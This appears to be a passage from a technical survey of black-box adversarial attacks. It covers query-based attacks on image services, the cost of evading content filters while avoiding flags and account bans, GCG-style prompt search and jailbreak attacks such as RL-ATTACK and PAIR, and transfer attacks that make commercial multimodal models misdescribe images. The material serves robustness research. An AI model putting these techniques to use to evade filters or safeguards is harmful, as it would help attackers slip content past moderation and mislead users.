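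Shen and colleagues attacked image services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent in 2024. Their method generates varied perturbations on four public classifiers, tries them on the service and uses the results to choose which classifier to use next. The attacks were untargeted and used 20 images per service, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. At ε = 16/255 (about 0.063), they succeeded on 70% to 90% of images and averaged 108 to 335 queries.

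Liu and colleagues needed far fewer queries, without using surrogates or scores. They tested their untargeted attack on Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent and Baidu with ImageNet photographs. At ε = 0.05, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of the photographs, depending on the service, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. This comes to about two cents and 10 to 46 seconds per photograph. At ε = 0.1, the success rate was at least 97% on every service, and the medians fell to 15 to 17 queries.

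The published averages suggest that the average number of queries per image fell about tenfold in two years, but the two groups count queries differently. Shen and colleagues, in the earlier study, include failed attacks and count each as 1,000 queries, while Liu and colleagues average over successful attacks only. In the earlier study's test of Amazon's service, for example, 20 images took 6,692 queries, of which six failures account for 6,000. Excluding those failures lowers the average from 335 queries to 49. The table gives the averages without failures for the other services.

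| Service | Shen and colleagues: success rate | Average queries, failures included | Average queries, successes only | Liu and colleagues: success rate | Average queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 70% | 335 | 49 | – | – |
| Microsoft | 90% | 133 | 36 | – | – |
| Baidu | 85% | 168 | 21 | 90% | 20 |
| Tencent | 90% | 108 | 9 | 75% | 20 |
| Google | – | – | – | 100% | 19 |
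| Imagga | – | – | – | 100% | 20 |

Most of the apparent fall in queries disappears on the two services that both groups attacked. The averages are nearly equal on Baidu, and the older attack needed fewer queries on Tencent. Liu and colleagues' main advance was achieving similar query counts without a surrogate model and with a slightly smaller perturbation.

### Why do Liu and colleagues succeed where older attacks struggled?

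These results are hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' warning that attacks on cloud services work poorly. The attack goal doesn't explain the difference, because both groups ran untargeted attacks at ε = 0.05. It does help explain why Ilyas and colleagues needed thousands of times more money in the hardest targeted setting. Liu and colleagues also didn't benefit from impossible pixel values or skipped encoding, since a commercial service accepts only valid image files and does its own preprocessing.

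Image size probably explains part of the difference. Wu and colleagues perturbed high-resolution photographs, whereas Liu and colleagues say their ImageNet images were 224 × 224 pixels. If they uploaded the images at that size, the services would have shrunk them little or not at all. The starting pattern may also survive processing better because it copies the photograph's frequencies, which are mostly low, and JPEG compression preserves low frequencies better than fine detail.

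The definition of success may matter more. The same attack succeeded on every photograph on Google's service, with an average of 19 queries, but on only 75% of photographs against ResNet-50, a public classifier from 2015, even with 200 queries. Google's model is unlikely to be so much weaker than ResNet-50.

A more likely explanation is that the top label on a labelling service is easier to change. ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 classes, most of which exclude one another. A labelling service has thousands of labels, and several can be correct at once. For example, "dog", "mammal" and "pet" can all be correct for a photograph of a spaniel. If two correct labels have nearly equal scores, a slight change to the image can swap their order. Liu and colleagues count any change in the top label as a success and don't report how often the new label was wrong.

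Shen and colleagues used a stricter test. The services they attacked return major and minor categories, and they required the major category to change because major categories differ more in meaning. Their attack still succeeded on most images, so a looser criterion can't account for all of the success on commercial services. But their attack used surrogates, so their results don't show how well an attack without surrogates would do under the stricter test.

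If top labels change so easily, random noise might also change them. On these services, Liu and colleagues compared their attack only with ADBA and report no test of random noise at the same ε. Such a test would show how much of the attack's success comes from the search.

The search seems to have contributed little to the attack's success. The fixed-block-size version succeeded on every photograph on Imagga at ε = 0.1, with a median of four queries. An attacker who starts with a pattern at full strength and keeps halving it tests sizes of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Getting below 0.1 therefore takes all four queries, leaving none for improving the pattern. On at least half of the photographs, the starting noise was probably enough by itself.

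On the other hand, the services didn't change their top label for just any perturbation. ADBA, which starts by brightening the whole image, succeeded on 53% of photographs on Google and 33% on Tencent at ε = 0.05. On ResNet-50, an open classifier, unstructured noise had to be at least six times larger than this on average to change the label, so the shape of the noise clearly matters there. It may matter less on a labelling service. A few hundred queries with unstructured noise would show whether it does, and would cost well under a dollar.

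About two cents per photograph is a credible price for an attack that only has to change the top label in some way, but few attackers have much to gain from turning "dog" into "mammal". An attacker who wants to get a photograph past a content filter has to change a particular decision, and the filter's owner may react to every failed attempt.

### When a blocked query costs more than an ordinary one

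Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure for attacks on such filters. A social network expects people to upload holiday photographs and lets them upload hundreds at once. If its filter flags a photograph as pornographic, the network may restrict or close the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose the cost

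cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the ordinary cost of a query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flag. On a paid labelling service, c_flagged is zero and the formula gives the prices above. On a social network, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that c_flagged is 1,000 to 10,000 times c₀.

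Researchers had designed label-only attacks to reduce Q_total. Debenedetti and colleagues ran existing attacks against ResNet-50 to find out how many of the queries a filter would flag, treating each photograph's original class as the forbidden one. Between 50% and 84% of the queries returned that class. RayS needed a median of 328 queries to reach a perturbation of 8/255, of which 244 would have been flagged. HopSkipJump needed 3,591, of which 1,789 would have been flagged. HopSkipJump therefore needed about eleven times as many queries as RayS in total, but only about seven times as many flagged queries.

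Attacks that use scores may be even easier to notice. They usually start from the forbidden image and change it step by step, so nearly every query before the last one is flagged. Label-only attacks often start from an image that already passes the filter and gradually make it more like the forbidden one, which gives the attacker some control over how often queries are flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues used this control to change how an attack measures the distance to the decision boundary. They compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Suppose 1,000 small steps separate the original image, which is flagged, from one that passes. Binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, but about half of them are flagged. An attacker who starts from the passing image and moves one step at a time may need 1,000 queries, but only the last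 is flagged. A compromise is to move about 32 steps at a time until a query is flagged, then return to the last image that passed and continue in single steps. This takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

The attacker can also stop each measurement early. With RayS, the attacker only needs to know that a new pattern is better than the old one, so Debenedetti and colleagues stopped measuring once the perturbation had shrunk by 10%. Many measurements then finished without triggering any flags.

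With both changes, RayS needed between 103 and 181 flagged queries to reach 8/255 on three laboratory tasks, less than half as many as before, but the total number of queries rose by a factor of two to three. On ImageNet, however, the version with strides reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and also used 8% fewer unflagged ones.

Avoiding a flagged query costs much more in attacks that limit the overall size of the perturbation (its Euclidean length) instead of the change to each pixel value. HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to test random directions at the boundary, where about half of the tests are flagged whatever the attacker does. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced these tests with distance measurements, which reduced flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised unflagged queries from about 800 to 1.1 million. At $1 per 1,000 queries, the attacker would pay over $1,100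 to avoid about 340 flags, or roughly $3.30 per flag.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, try to avoid such lopsided exchanges by minimising the total cost instead of the number of flags. They modify binary search to test fewer points that are likely to be flagged, and choose random directions that are more likely to lead to unflagged images. On standard image benchmarks, they report improvements of up to 40% over earlier methods in some settings.

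Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, which rates each picture from 1 ("highly unlikely") to 5 ("highly likely"). They counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a flag and used 200 ImageNet photographs that an open classifier had labelled unsuitable with high confidence. The original RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median perturbation of 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. The modified version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged.

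These perturbations were four times as large as those RayS found on ResNet-50 with a similar number of queries. People could see them but could still tell what the picture showed. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the perturbations were larger because 8-bit images have coarse steps. RayS normally distinguishes perturbations that differ in size by 0.001, about a quarter of one step, so it can no longer detect many of the small improvements it depends on.

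At $1 per 1,000 queries, the original attack costs 23 cents per image and the modified one 31 cents. The modified attack becomes cheaper once each flag adds about as much cost as one ordinary query. In October 2023, Meta's published policy was to block accounts from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. If an attacker abandons each account after seven flags, the original attack uses up 25 accounts per image and the modified one 12. For 1,000 images, the original attack would need about 24,600 accounts and $225 in queries, and the modified one about 11,300 accounts and $311.

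The detector's own API had no such penalties, because its customers are expected to send it unsuitable images. If a social network used a detector that anyone can buy, an attacker could run the whole search through the paid API and upload only the finished picture. The account penalties therefore protect a platform best when its filter is private, or differs enough from the commercial version that the finished picture no longer passes.

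## Why is per-input querying harder against generative models?

The attacks described so far all rely on a label or a score, and a chat model that accepts images normally returns neither. Given a photograph of a panda, it writes a few sentences describing the animal. If the attacker changes some pixels and resends the photograph, the wording changes slightly. The attacker then has to work out whether the pixels caused the change and whether the new wording is closer to the intended wrong answer.

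### Turning text into a measurement

HopSkipJump and RayS search for the boundary between one label and another. Free text has no such boundary until someone decides which answers count as wrong. For example, "a panda eating bamboo" and "a black-and-white bear chewing a green stalk" describe the same picture but share few words. "A panda" and "a toy panda" differ by only one word, and an attacker might or might not count the second as a success.

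Researchers often leave this decision to another language model. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) attacked GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using 100 pairs of images. They altered the first image in each pair to try to make the model describe the second. The model then described both the altered image and the second image, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were. A rating of 0.3 or more counted as a success.

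The success rates depend heavily on this threshold. At 0.3, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's best attack succeeded on 97% of images for GPT-5, 85% for Gemini and 70% for Claude. At 0.5 the rates were 69%, 59% and 31%, and at 0.7 they were 45%, 40% and 11%. They also checked the descriptions for three keywords chosen for each target. On GPT-5, 91% of the descriptions mentioned or implied at least one keyword, but only 22% covered all three, so many of the successes were partial matches. Still, the automatic judge agreed with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 93.7% of 300 answers from a version of the attack.

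A judge adds cost and error to every measurement an attacker makes during a search. A GPT-4o rating cost about $0.001, compared with $0.0013 to $0.0018 for a call to the victim model. An attacker could avoid this fee by running an open model as the judge, but any judge will sometimes rate two equivalent descriptions differently. A search that keeps whatever scores better will therefore keep some changes that had no effect on the victim.

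An attacker who writes the prompt can avoid needing a judge by asking a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a dog in this picture?" The chat model then acts as a two-label classifier, and label-only attacks apply again in principle. But someone who wants a shop's chatbot to misread a photograph doesn't choose the question, and a perturbation that changes the answer to one question may not change the model's general description of the image.

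A yes-or-no answer also gives almost no information when the image is far from the boundary. For a photograph of a panda, the answer is "no" after nearly every small change. Targeted attacks on classifiers avoid this by starting from a picture of the target class, but they are slow. Even after 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's typical perturbation was larger than the 16/255 that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy allowed.

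### Answers that vary by themselves

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same image and question can produce different descriptions. If an attacker changes the input and compares one answer from before with one from after, the difference may be due to chance.

Suppose the judge's rating of an unchanged image varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a useful change to the image raises the average rating by 0.01. The attacker has to average 50 answers for each version of the image, or 100 queries in all, to make the noise in the comparison as small as the improvement. The comparison will still favour the worse version about one time in six. Detecting an improvement of 0.001 with the same reliability takes 10,000 queries.

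Searches along a boundary have a similar problem, because the same image near the boundary sometimes gets the right answer and sometimes the wrong one. A single misleading answer early in a binary search makes the attacker continue searching in the wrong half.

Developers used to be able to remove most of this randomness by lowering the temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely tokens, but on the newest models they often can't. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave the temperature out of any request where the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't let them switch reasoning off. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software. That interface also ignores the "seed", a number meant to make random choices repeatable.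 It returns only one answer per request, so an attacker who wants 50 answers about an image has to pay for the image 50 times.

### Which APIs return token probabilities?

Token probabilities would solve much of this problem, because they can change while the text stays the same. If the attacker asks whether the picture contains a dog, the probability of "yes" might rise from 0.1% to 0.2% while the model still answers "no". Seeing these probabilities gives the attacker score access, which reduced the number of queries in Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack about 230-fold.

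The probabilities have to include the attacker's target token. If an API returns only the most likely candidates and the target isn't among them, the attacker can't tell whether a change to the input has made it more likely. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a limit of five candidates per position, which OpenAI has since raised to 20.

But OpenAI has also withdrawn log probabilities from its strongest models. In its GPT-6 guide, it tells developers to remove the log probability and temperature settings whenever reasoning is on. This rules out both settings for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The restriction doesn't apply to GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when they run without reasoning.

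Claude's OpenAI-compatible interface accepts requests for log probabilities but ignores them, and the corresponding response field is always empty. Anthropic also lists "logit_bias", which makes chosen tokens more or less likely, as an ignored field.

Google gives callers more access to log probabilities. In July 2025 it announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). According to the Google Cloud reference, callers can request them for the output tokens and choose how many top candidates to see. LangChain, a software library for building on language models, gives the permitted range as 1 to 20.

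Developers have run into limits there as well. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a post on Google's developer forum, one reported that Google's newer Interactions API lacked these settings, although the older interface still had them. In an older thread, *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 Flash reported an error after three calls because the account had reached its daily limit on requests with log probabilities. Google has long since replaced that model, but a similar cap would stop a query-based search almost immediately.

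Reasoning makes answer probabilities less useful to the attacker, even where an API returns them. A reasoning model writes out its working before answering, and the probabilities of its answer depend on that working as well as on the image and the question. Because the working varies between attempts, two identical requests can give different probabilities for "yes", so the attacker still has to average over many queries.

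### Refining an image with the victim's answers

AttackVLM, published in 2023, is one of the few attacks that use a generative model's answers to steer a targeted perturbation directly. It first computes a perturbation on a surrogate model. Its query-based version then sends altered copies of the image to the victim model, compares the answers and estimates which direction of change brings the answers closer to the target, much as evolution strategies do with scores.

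Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran this version with about 800 victim queries and 20 minutes per image. It succeeded on 3% of images for GPT-5, 2% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also tested it with fewer queries, to match their own attack. The table also includes their results for AttackVLM with the same surrogate and no victim queries.

| AttackVLM's victim queries per image | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
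|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| 61 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 121 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 241 | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| About 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |

The queries made no measurable difference. The perturbation from the surrogate did as well before any queries to the victim model. With 100 images per model, three successes are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 8.5%, so chance could easily produce all the differences in the table.

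AttackVLM's search was also short, with its 800 queries spread over eight steps, or 100 per step. If each query tests one random pattern on a 224 × 224 image, the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.026 with the true gradient, even if the scores are perfect. Ilyas and colleagues made up for equally poor estimates by taking hundreds of steps, and they could see the probability of the target class, whereas AttackVLM had only descriptions to work from.

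Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy have an interest in this comparison, because they are comparing AttackVLM with their own method. At 121 queries per image, their method reached the 97%, 85% and 70% given above. But it uses the victim's answers only to find out which parts of the photograph matter most, and computes the perturbation on eight open image encoders, an approach covered in the next section. AttackVLM had the same number of queries but started from a single encoder, an older and fairly small version of CLIP. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report no run in which AttackVLM's refinement began from a stronger perturbation. Their results are therefore good evidence that a few hundred queries can't make up for a weak starting perturbation, but they don't show whether the same queries could improve a strong one.

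Queries to generative models cost little enough that price was not the obstacle. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method called the victim model 121 times per image, which cost $0.15 on GPT-5 and $0.21 on Gemini and Claude. At the same price per call, AttackVLM's 800 queries would cost between $1.02 and $1.41, or $1.27 to $1.76 per 1,000 queries, which is not much more than the $1 that an image-labelling service charges. Liu and colleagues needed only about 20 queries per photograph on such services, partly because any change of the top label counted as a success, and partly because they could see clearly from each answer whether the label had changed.

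Cost starts to matter if the attacker sends more queries to make up for uninformative answers. Ilyas and colleagues' attack with scores uses 11,550 queries, which would cost $15 to $20 at these prices and take just under five hours at AttackVLM's pace of about 1.5 seconds each. An attacker with a single valuable image could afford that. The label-only version uses 2.7 million queries, which would cost $3,400 to $4,800 and take 47 days if sent one after another. Because a chat model's answers vary, attacking one would take even more queries.

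### Searching over words

Text raises a further difficulty, because an attacker can't change a word slightly. In an image, an attacker can raise a pixel value by one level out of 255, which usually has a small effect. Changing a token means replacing it with another entry in the model's vocabulary, and neighbouring entries may be unrelated. The shortcuts that make image attacks efficient, such as shrinking the step size or changing a whole block of pixels together, have no direct equivalent for text.

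If an attacker can change L tokens in a prompt and the vocabulary has V entries, there are about L × V ways to swap a single token. BERT, an older language model that researchers often use for classification, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so 20 positions allow about 610,000 single-token swaps. There are about 177 billion ways to swap two tokens at once, and about 5 × 10⁸⁹ ways to fill all 20 positions. Many newer models have larger vocabularies, which increases these numbers.

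An attacker with the weights can avoid most of this work with greedy coordinate gradient, a search method best known for producing suffixes that work across many prompts. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, even though the attacker can't change them freely. If token a stands at position i, the effect of replacing it with token b is roughly

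change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · gᵢ,

where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two tokens and gᵢ is the gradient at position i. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and simple multiplication then gives an estimate for each of the 610,440 swaps.

The estimates are crude, because replacing a token is a large jump and the gradient describes only small movements. The attacker therefore uses them to make a shortlist. A single step of the search goes like this:

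1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. Keep the most promising replacements at each position, say 256, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Pick some of these at random, say 512, and run the model on each to measure the actual loss.
4. Make the swap with the best result and start again from the new prompt.

An API returns no gradient, so an attacker who relies only on queries can't use one to shortlist swaps. If the model's vocabulary were the size of BERT's, testing every swap would take 610,440 queries per step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a query with 100 input tokens and 50 output tokens costs $0.0035. At that price, one exhaustive step would cost about $2,100 and a hundred steps about $214,000. With 512 tests per step, a hundred steps would cost about $179.

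The attacker could also test 512 swaps chosen at random from the whole vocabulary. The chance of including any of the 100 best swaps is only about 8%, but the best of the 512 would, on average, rank about 1,200th out of 610,440, within the top 0.2%. Random swaps might therefore still make progress, though more slowly, as long as the attacker can tell which of them is best.

Comparing the swaps requires a loss, usually calculated from the probability the model assigns to the answer the attacker wants. Without token probabilities, the attacker sees only the text of the 512 replies. If the model refuses all 512 requests, the replies may differ in wording but give no reliable ranking of the swaps. An attacker targeting GPT-6 Astra therefore has neither the gradient needed to produce the shortlist nor the scores that would make a shortlist unnecessary.

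### How text attacks manage with few queries

Text classifiers are easier to attack than chat models because they return a label. Recent attacks on them need few queries because they use another way to shortlist candidate changes, usually by replacing words only with synonyms. If each of 20 words has 50 synonyms, there are 1,000 possible single swaps, although there are still about 10³⁴ combinations. Using synonyms also helps preserve the text's meaning for a human reader, which the attacker wants.

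Most label-only attacks on text search these combinations greedily: they choose a replacement for one word, keep it and move on to the next. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can rule out good solutions early, because a replacement that looked best by itself may be a poor choice once other words have changed.

The attack starts by replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can. After that, it repeatedly picks a word that still differs from the original and proposes another synonym, returning to the same word as often as needed. Before sending the new text to the victim classifier, it scores the text on how often changes at that position have appeared in earlier successful texts, and on the text's quality, including its grammar and similarity to the original. The attack usually drops a low-scoring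 text without a query, but occasionally sends one to avoid getting stuck. Most of the filtering therefore happens on the attacker's own computer, without query fees.

Guo and colleagues report better results than earlier label-only attacks on four datasets and six language models, including GPT-4o. Label-only methods can thus attack a chat model if its task is to choose from a fixed set of labels, as in an application that sorts reviews or flags messages.

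*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to propose the replacement tokens, learning by trial and error which ones lower the victim's confidence in the correct answer. To attack a new text, it removes each token in turn to see which matter most, then tries the model's proposals at those positions. On classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, this reduced accuracy to about 2% or less within 20 queries per text. However, the attack relies on confidence scores, and the 20 queries don't include those used in training, which ran against the same classifiers. An attacker would have to make those training queries to the victim as well, or train on a substitute.

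To attack generative models, Chen and colleagues trained their attacker on a substitute, Llama Guard, an open safety classifier that returns a confidence score. They then sent the prompts it altered to the chat models, and Llama Guard or OpenAI's moderation service judged whether each reply was unsafe. Training made the attack more successful in all six tests, so what the attacker learned from a classifier with scores carried over, at least partly, to models that return only text.

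PAIR is an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the whole prompt. It doesn't have to search the 610,440 possible single-token swaps, and its language model can make some use of a reply's wording, which a numerical search cannot. The trained attacker used fewer queries than PAIR in all six tests but drew out more unsafe replies in only four.

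## Can the gradient be computed on another model instead?

An attacker who can't get a useful gradient from the victim's answers can use surrogates instead, but the attack transfers only if they and the victim respond to the same changes in similar ways. Against commercial models that accept images, it has three steps:

1. Choose the surrogates, usually several open models.
2. Optimise δ on the surrogates, within the usual bound ε.
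3. Send x + δ to the victim once.

Most of these attacks use only image encoders as surrogates, rather than whole chat models. An image encoder is the part of a multimodal model that converts a picture into lists of numbers, called features, for the language model to process. CLIP is popular because its training on captions gives two photographs of dogs similar features even if they share few pixels.

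The attacker picks a target image, say a photograph of a dog, and alters a photograph of a panda until the encoders give it much the same features as the dog. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, start from an objective of this kind:

minimise Σᵢ [1 − cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x_t))], subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j.

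Here fᵢ gives the features from encoder i, x_t is the target image, and cos is the cosine similarity. The sum is zero if, for every encoder, the features of the two images point in the same direction.

Jia and colleagues minimise this with the same loop as projected gradient descent, using 300 steps of size 1/255 on three encoders and ε = 16/255.

Attackers used to train many of their surrogates on the victim's answers. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained substitutes for classifiers on Amazon's and Google's platforms with 800 queries to each. Amazon's classifier then misclassified 96% of the adversarial examples made with the substitutes, and Google's misclassified 89%. At $1 per 1,000 queries, training a substitute this way has a one-time cost of 80 cents. But those victims were simple classifiers, and copying a modern chat model takes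 far more queries. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and trained their own models on the answers. It called this a violation of its terms and described work on detecting it. The companies wanted Claude's abilities rather than a gradient, but an attacker who trained a surrogate this way would produce similar traffic.

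### Overfitting to the surrogate

Many solutions to the objective above are useless to the attacker. Every encoder responds strongly to some patterns that other models don't respond to. With 150,528 pixel values to adjust, the optimisation can easily find such patterns and make the features match without making the victim model any more likely to recognise a dog in the picture.

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of matching an altered image to a target image. Matching the whole altered image to the whole target produced the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on commercial models. They also examined images from three older attacks that had failed. The perturbations resembled uniform noise with no recognisable content, and GPT-4o gave vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry"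 or "abstract", for 6% to 21% of the images that failed against it.

The paper's own attack, M-Attack, adds one operation to each step. Before computing the features, the attacker crops the altered image to a random rectangle covering 50% to 100% of its area, then enlarges the crop to full size. Each step uses a different rectangle. This type of encoder divides its input into a fixed grid of patches, so a pattern that depends on exact positions in the grid stops working when the crop shifts and stretches it. Patterns that suggest a dog at many positions and sizes keep lowering the loss, and the perturbation gradually fills with them.

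M-Attack works less well when the crops are small. With crops of 10% to 40% of the image, it succeeded on 57% of images against GPT-4o and none against Claude 3.5. With crops of 50% to 100%, it succeeded on 95% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5. Small crops vary a lot but overlap little, so successive steps may pull the perturbation in different directions. Rotating or shifting the image instead of cropping it also gave decent results, while random colour changes did much worse, so the benefit seems to come from moving and cutting the picture rather than from variety in general.

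Using several encoders has a similar effect, because a pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one encoder doesn't lower the loss on the others. Li and colleagues used three versions of CLIP, with patch sizes of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. The small patches produce fine detail in the perturbation, and the large ones preserve its overall structure. Success fell by about 40% when they used a single encoder.

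The best encoder to include depends on the victim. Without the 14-pixel encoder, the success rate fell from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0. Removing the 32-pixel encoder hardly affected those two models but reduced the rate on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%. An attacker who can't test on the victim has no direct way to know which encoder matters, and this is another reason to include several.

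Additional surrogates help less if they resemble the ones already in use. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks the price limits of AI agents, reports success rates on GPT-4o of about 13% and 16% with single surrogates, 41% with both together and 45% with four. In a small test on other image encoders, the attack succeeded for 82% of images against a CLIP encoder but only 45% against SigLIP and 39% against InternViT, which were trained differently. The perturbation had evidently exploited some features specific to CLIP.

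Restricting the perturbation can also discourage such shortcuts. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) controls which spatial frequencies the optimisation uses. This improved transfer to most victim models even when the surrogates were similar to one another, with the clearest gains on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### Matching parts as well as the whole

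A CLIP encoder produces one feature vector for the whole image and another for each patch. M-Attack uses only the whole-image vector, which may capture "a dog on grass" but lose detail about the dog. FOA-Attack, by Jia and colleagues, also uses the patch vectors. It groups those of each image into three clusters, then matches the altered image's clusters to the target's using optimal transport, which finds the matching between two sets with the smallest total difference. The loss for each encoder is the mismatch between the whole-image vectors plus 0.2 times the mismatch between the clusters.

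FOA-Attack also changes the weight of each encoder during the optimisation. If the loss on one encoder is falling quickly, that encoder gets less weight in the next step. Without this adjustment, the optimisation could make most of its progress on the easiest encoder.

Jia and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 images, counting an attack as successful if the automatic similarity rating exceeded 0.5. FOA-Attack succeeded on 75.1% of images against GPT-4o and 11.9% against Claude 3.5, compared with 60.3% and 6.0% for M-Attack.

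Part of this advantage comes from a second attempt, because FOA-Attack optimises a failed image again with five clusters instead of three. In a test on GPT-4o with 100 images, M-Attack succeeded on 73%, FOA-Attack with three clusters on 76%, and FOA-Attack with the second attempt on 81%. Five of the eight percentage points gained therefore came from the second attempt, which M-Attack wasn't allowed. If the attacker learns of the failure from the victim model, the attack is also no longer limited to a single submission.

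### Choosing where to change the picture

VISTA-Proxy, a version of VISTA, the method that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested against AttackVLM, sends nothing to the victim until the image is finished. To find which parts of the photograph matter most, it queries Qwen3-VL, an open model on the attacker's own computer, instead of the victim.

The attacker covers one part of the photograph with a grey square and asks the model three questions. The first asks for a neutral description, the second tests whether the model reports the target object, and the third encourages it to do so. Repeating this for 40 squares takes 120 questions, and one more gives a description of the uncovered photograph for comparison. Parts of the photograph score highly if covering them changes the description a lot or makes the model more likely to report the target. The attack then concentrates the perturbation on the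 high-scoring parts and optimises it on eight encoders.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested all three attacks on 100 pairs of images, with ε = 16/255 and the 0.3 threshold from the previous section.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Optimisation time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% | 1.12 minutes |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% | 3.19 minutes |
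| VISTA-Proxy | 93% | 81% | 64% | 6.35 minutes |

The differences on GPT-5 and Gemini are too small to mean much with 100 images. The difference on Claude is much larger than chance would explain. The 95% confidence interval is 54% to 73% for VISTA-Proxy and 13% to 29% for FOA-Attack.

A test suggests that VISTA-Proxy's advantage does not come from its extra encoders (it uses eight, while the other two attacks use three). The test removed the search for important regions from the version that queries the victim. That version's success rate on Claude fell from 70% to 19%, almost the same as FOA-Attack's, but on GPT-5 it fell only from 97% to 91%.

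FOA-Attack's low rate on Claude may not be typical, though. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested the same attack with a much stricter similarity threshold of 0.8. It succeeded most often on Claude 4.6, on 13.7% of images, compared with 5.5% on Gemini 3.1 and 3.4% on GPT-5.4. The average similarity on Claude was 0.43. The average could hardly have been that high if only 20% of images had reached 0.3, because it would be just 0.44 even if every success scored 1 and every failure scored just below 0.3. FOA-Attack must therefore have reached 0.3 on Claude much more often in this study than in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. The difference could come from a different Claude 4.6 model, different settings or a different judge.

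### What counts as a success

A stricter threshold lowers M-Attack's success rate too. When Li and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o with 1,000 images, it succeeded on 87% at a threshold of 0.3, 61% at 0.5, 23% at 0.8 and 6% at 0.9. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which presents another attack using CLIP surrogates, points out that answers about the target can still include details from the original photograph.

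Letting the model reason before it answers doesn't seem to protect it much. M-Attack succeeded on 94 of 100 images against OpenAI's o1, about the same rate as against GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning is entirely in text, while the image goes through much the same encoder as in the ordinary model. The model would then reason from whatever features the encoder produced, even if the attack had changed them.

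Transfer still works on later models. IAU-FOA, the attack for open models from the first section, reached an average success rate of 66.7% on five models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini-3.7-Flash. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports that the strongest earlier attack averaged 45.2% on the same 1,000 pairs of images. The improvement was largest on GPT-5.6-Luna, from 25.0% to 55.7%, and smallest on Claude Opus 5, at 7.3 percentage points. Attacks can transfer unevenly to new models, as the earlier attack's rate on Luna was 20.2 points below its average.

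### The effect of a smaller ε

These attacks need a fairly large perturbation. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran M-Attack with three bounds:

| ε | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 63% | 45% | 4% |
| 16/255 | 96% | 81% | 9% |

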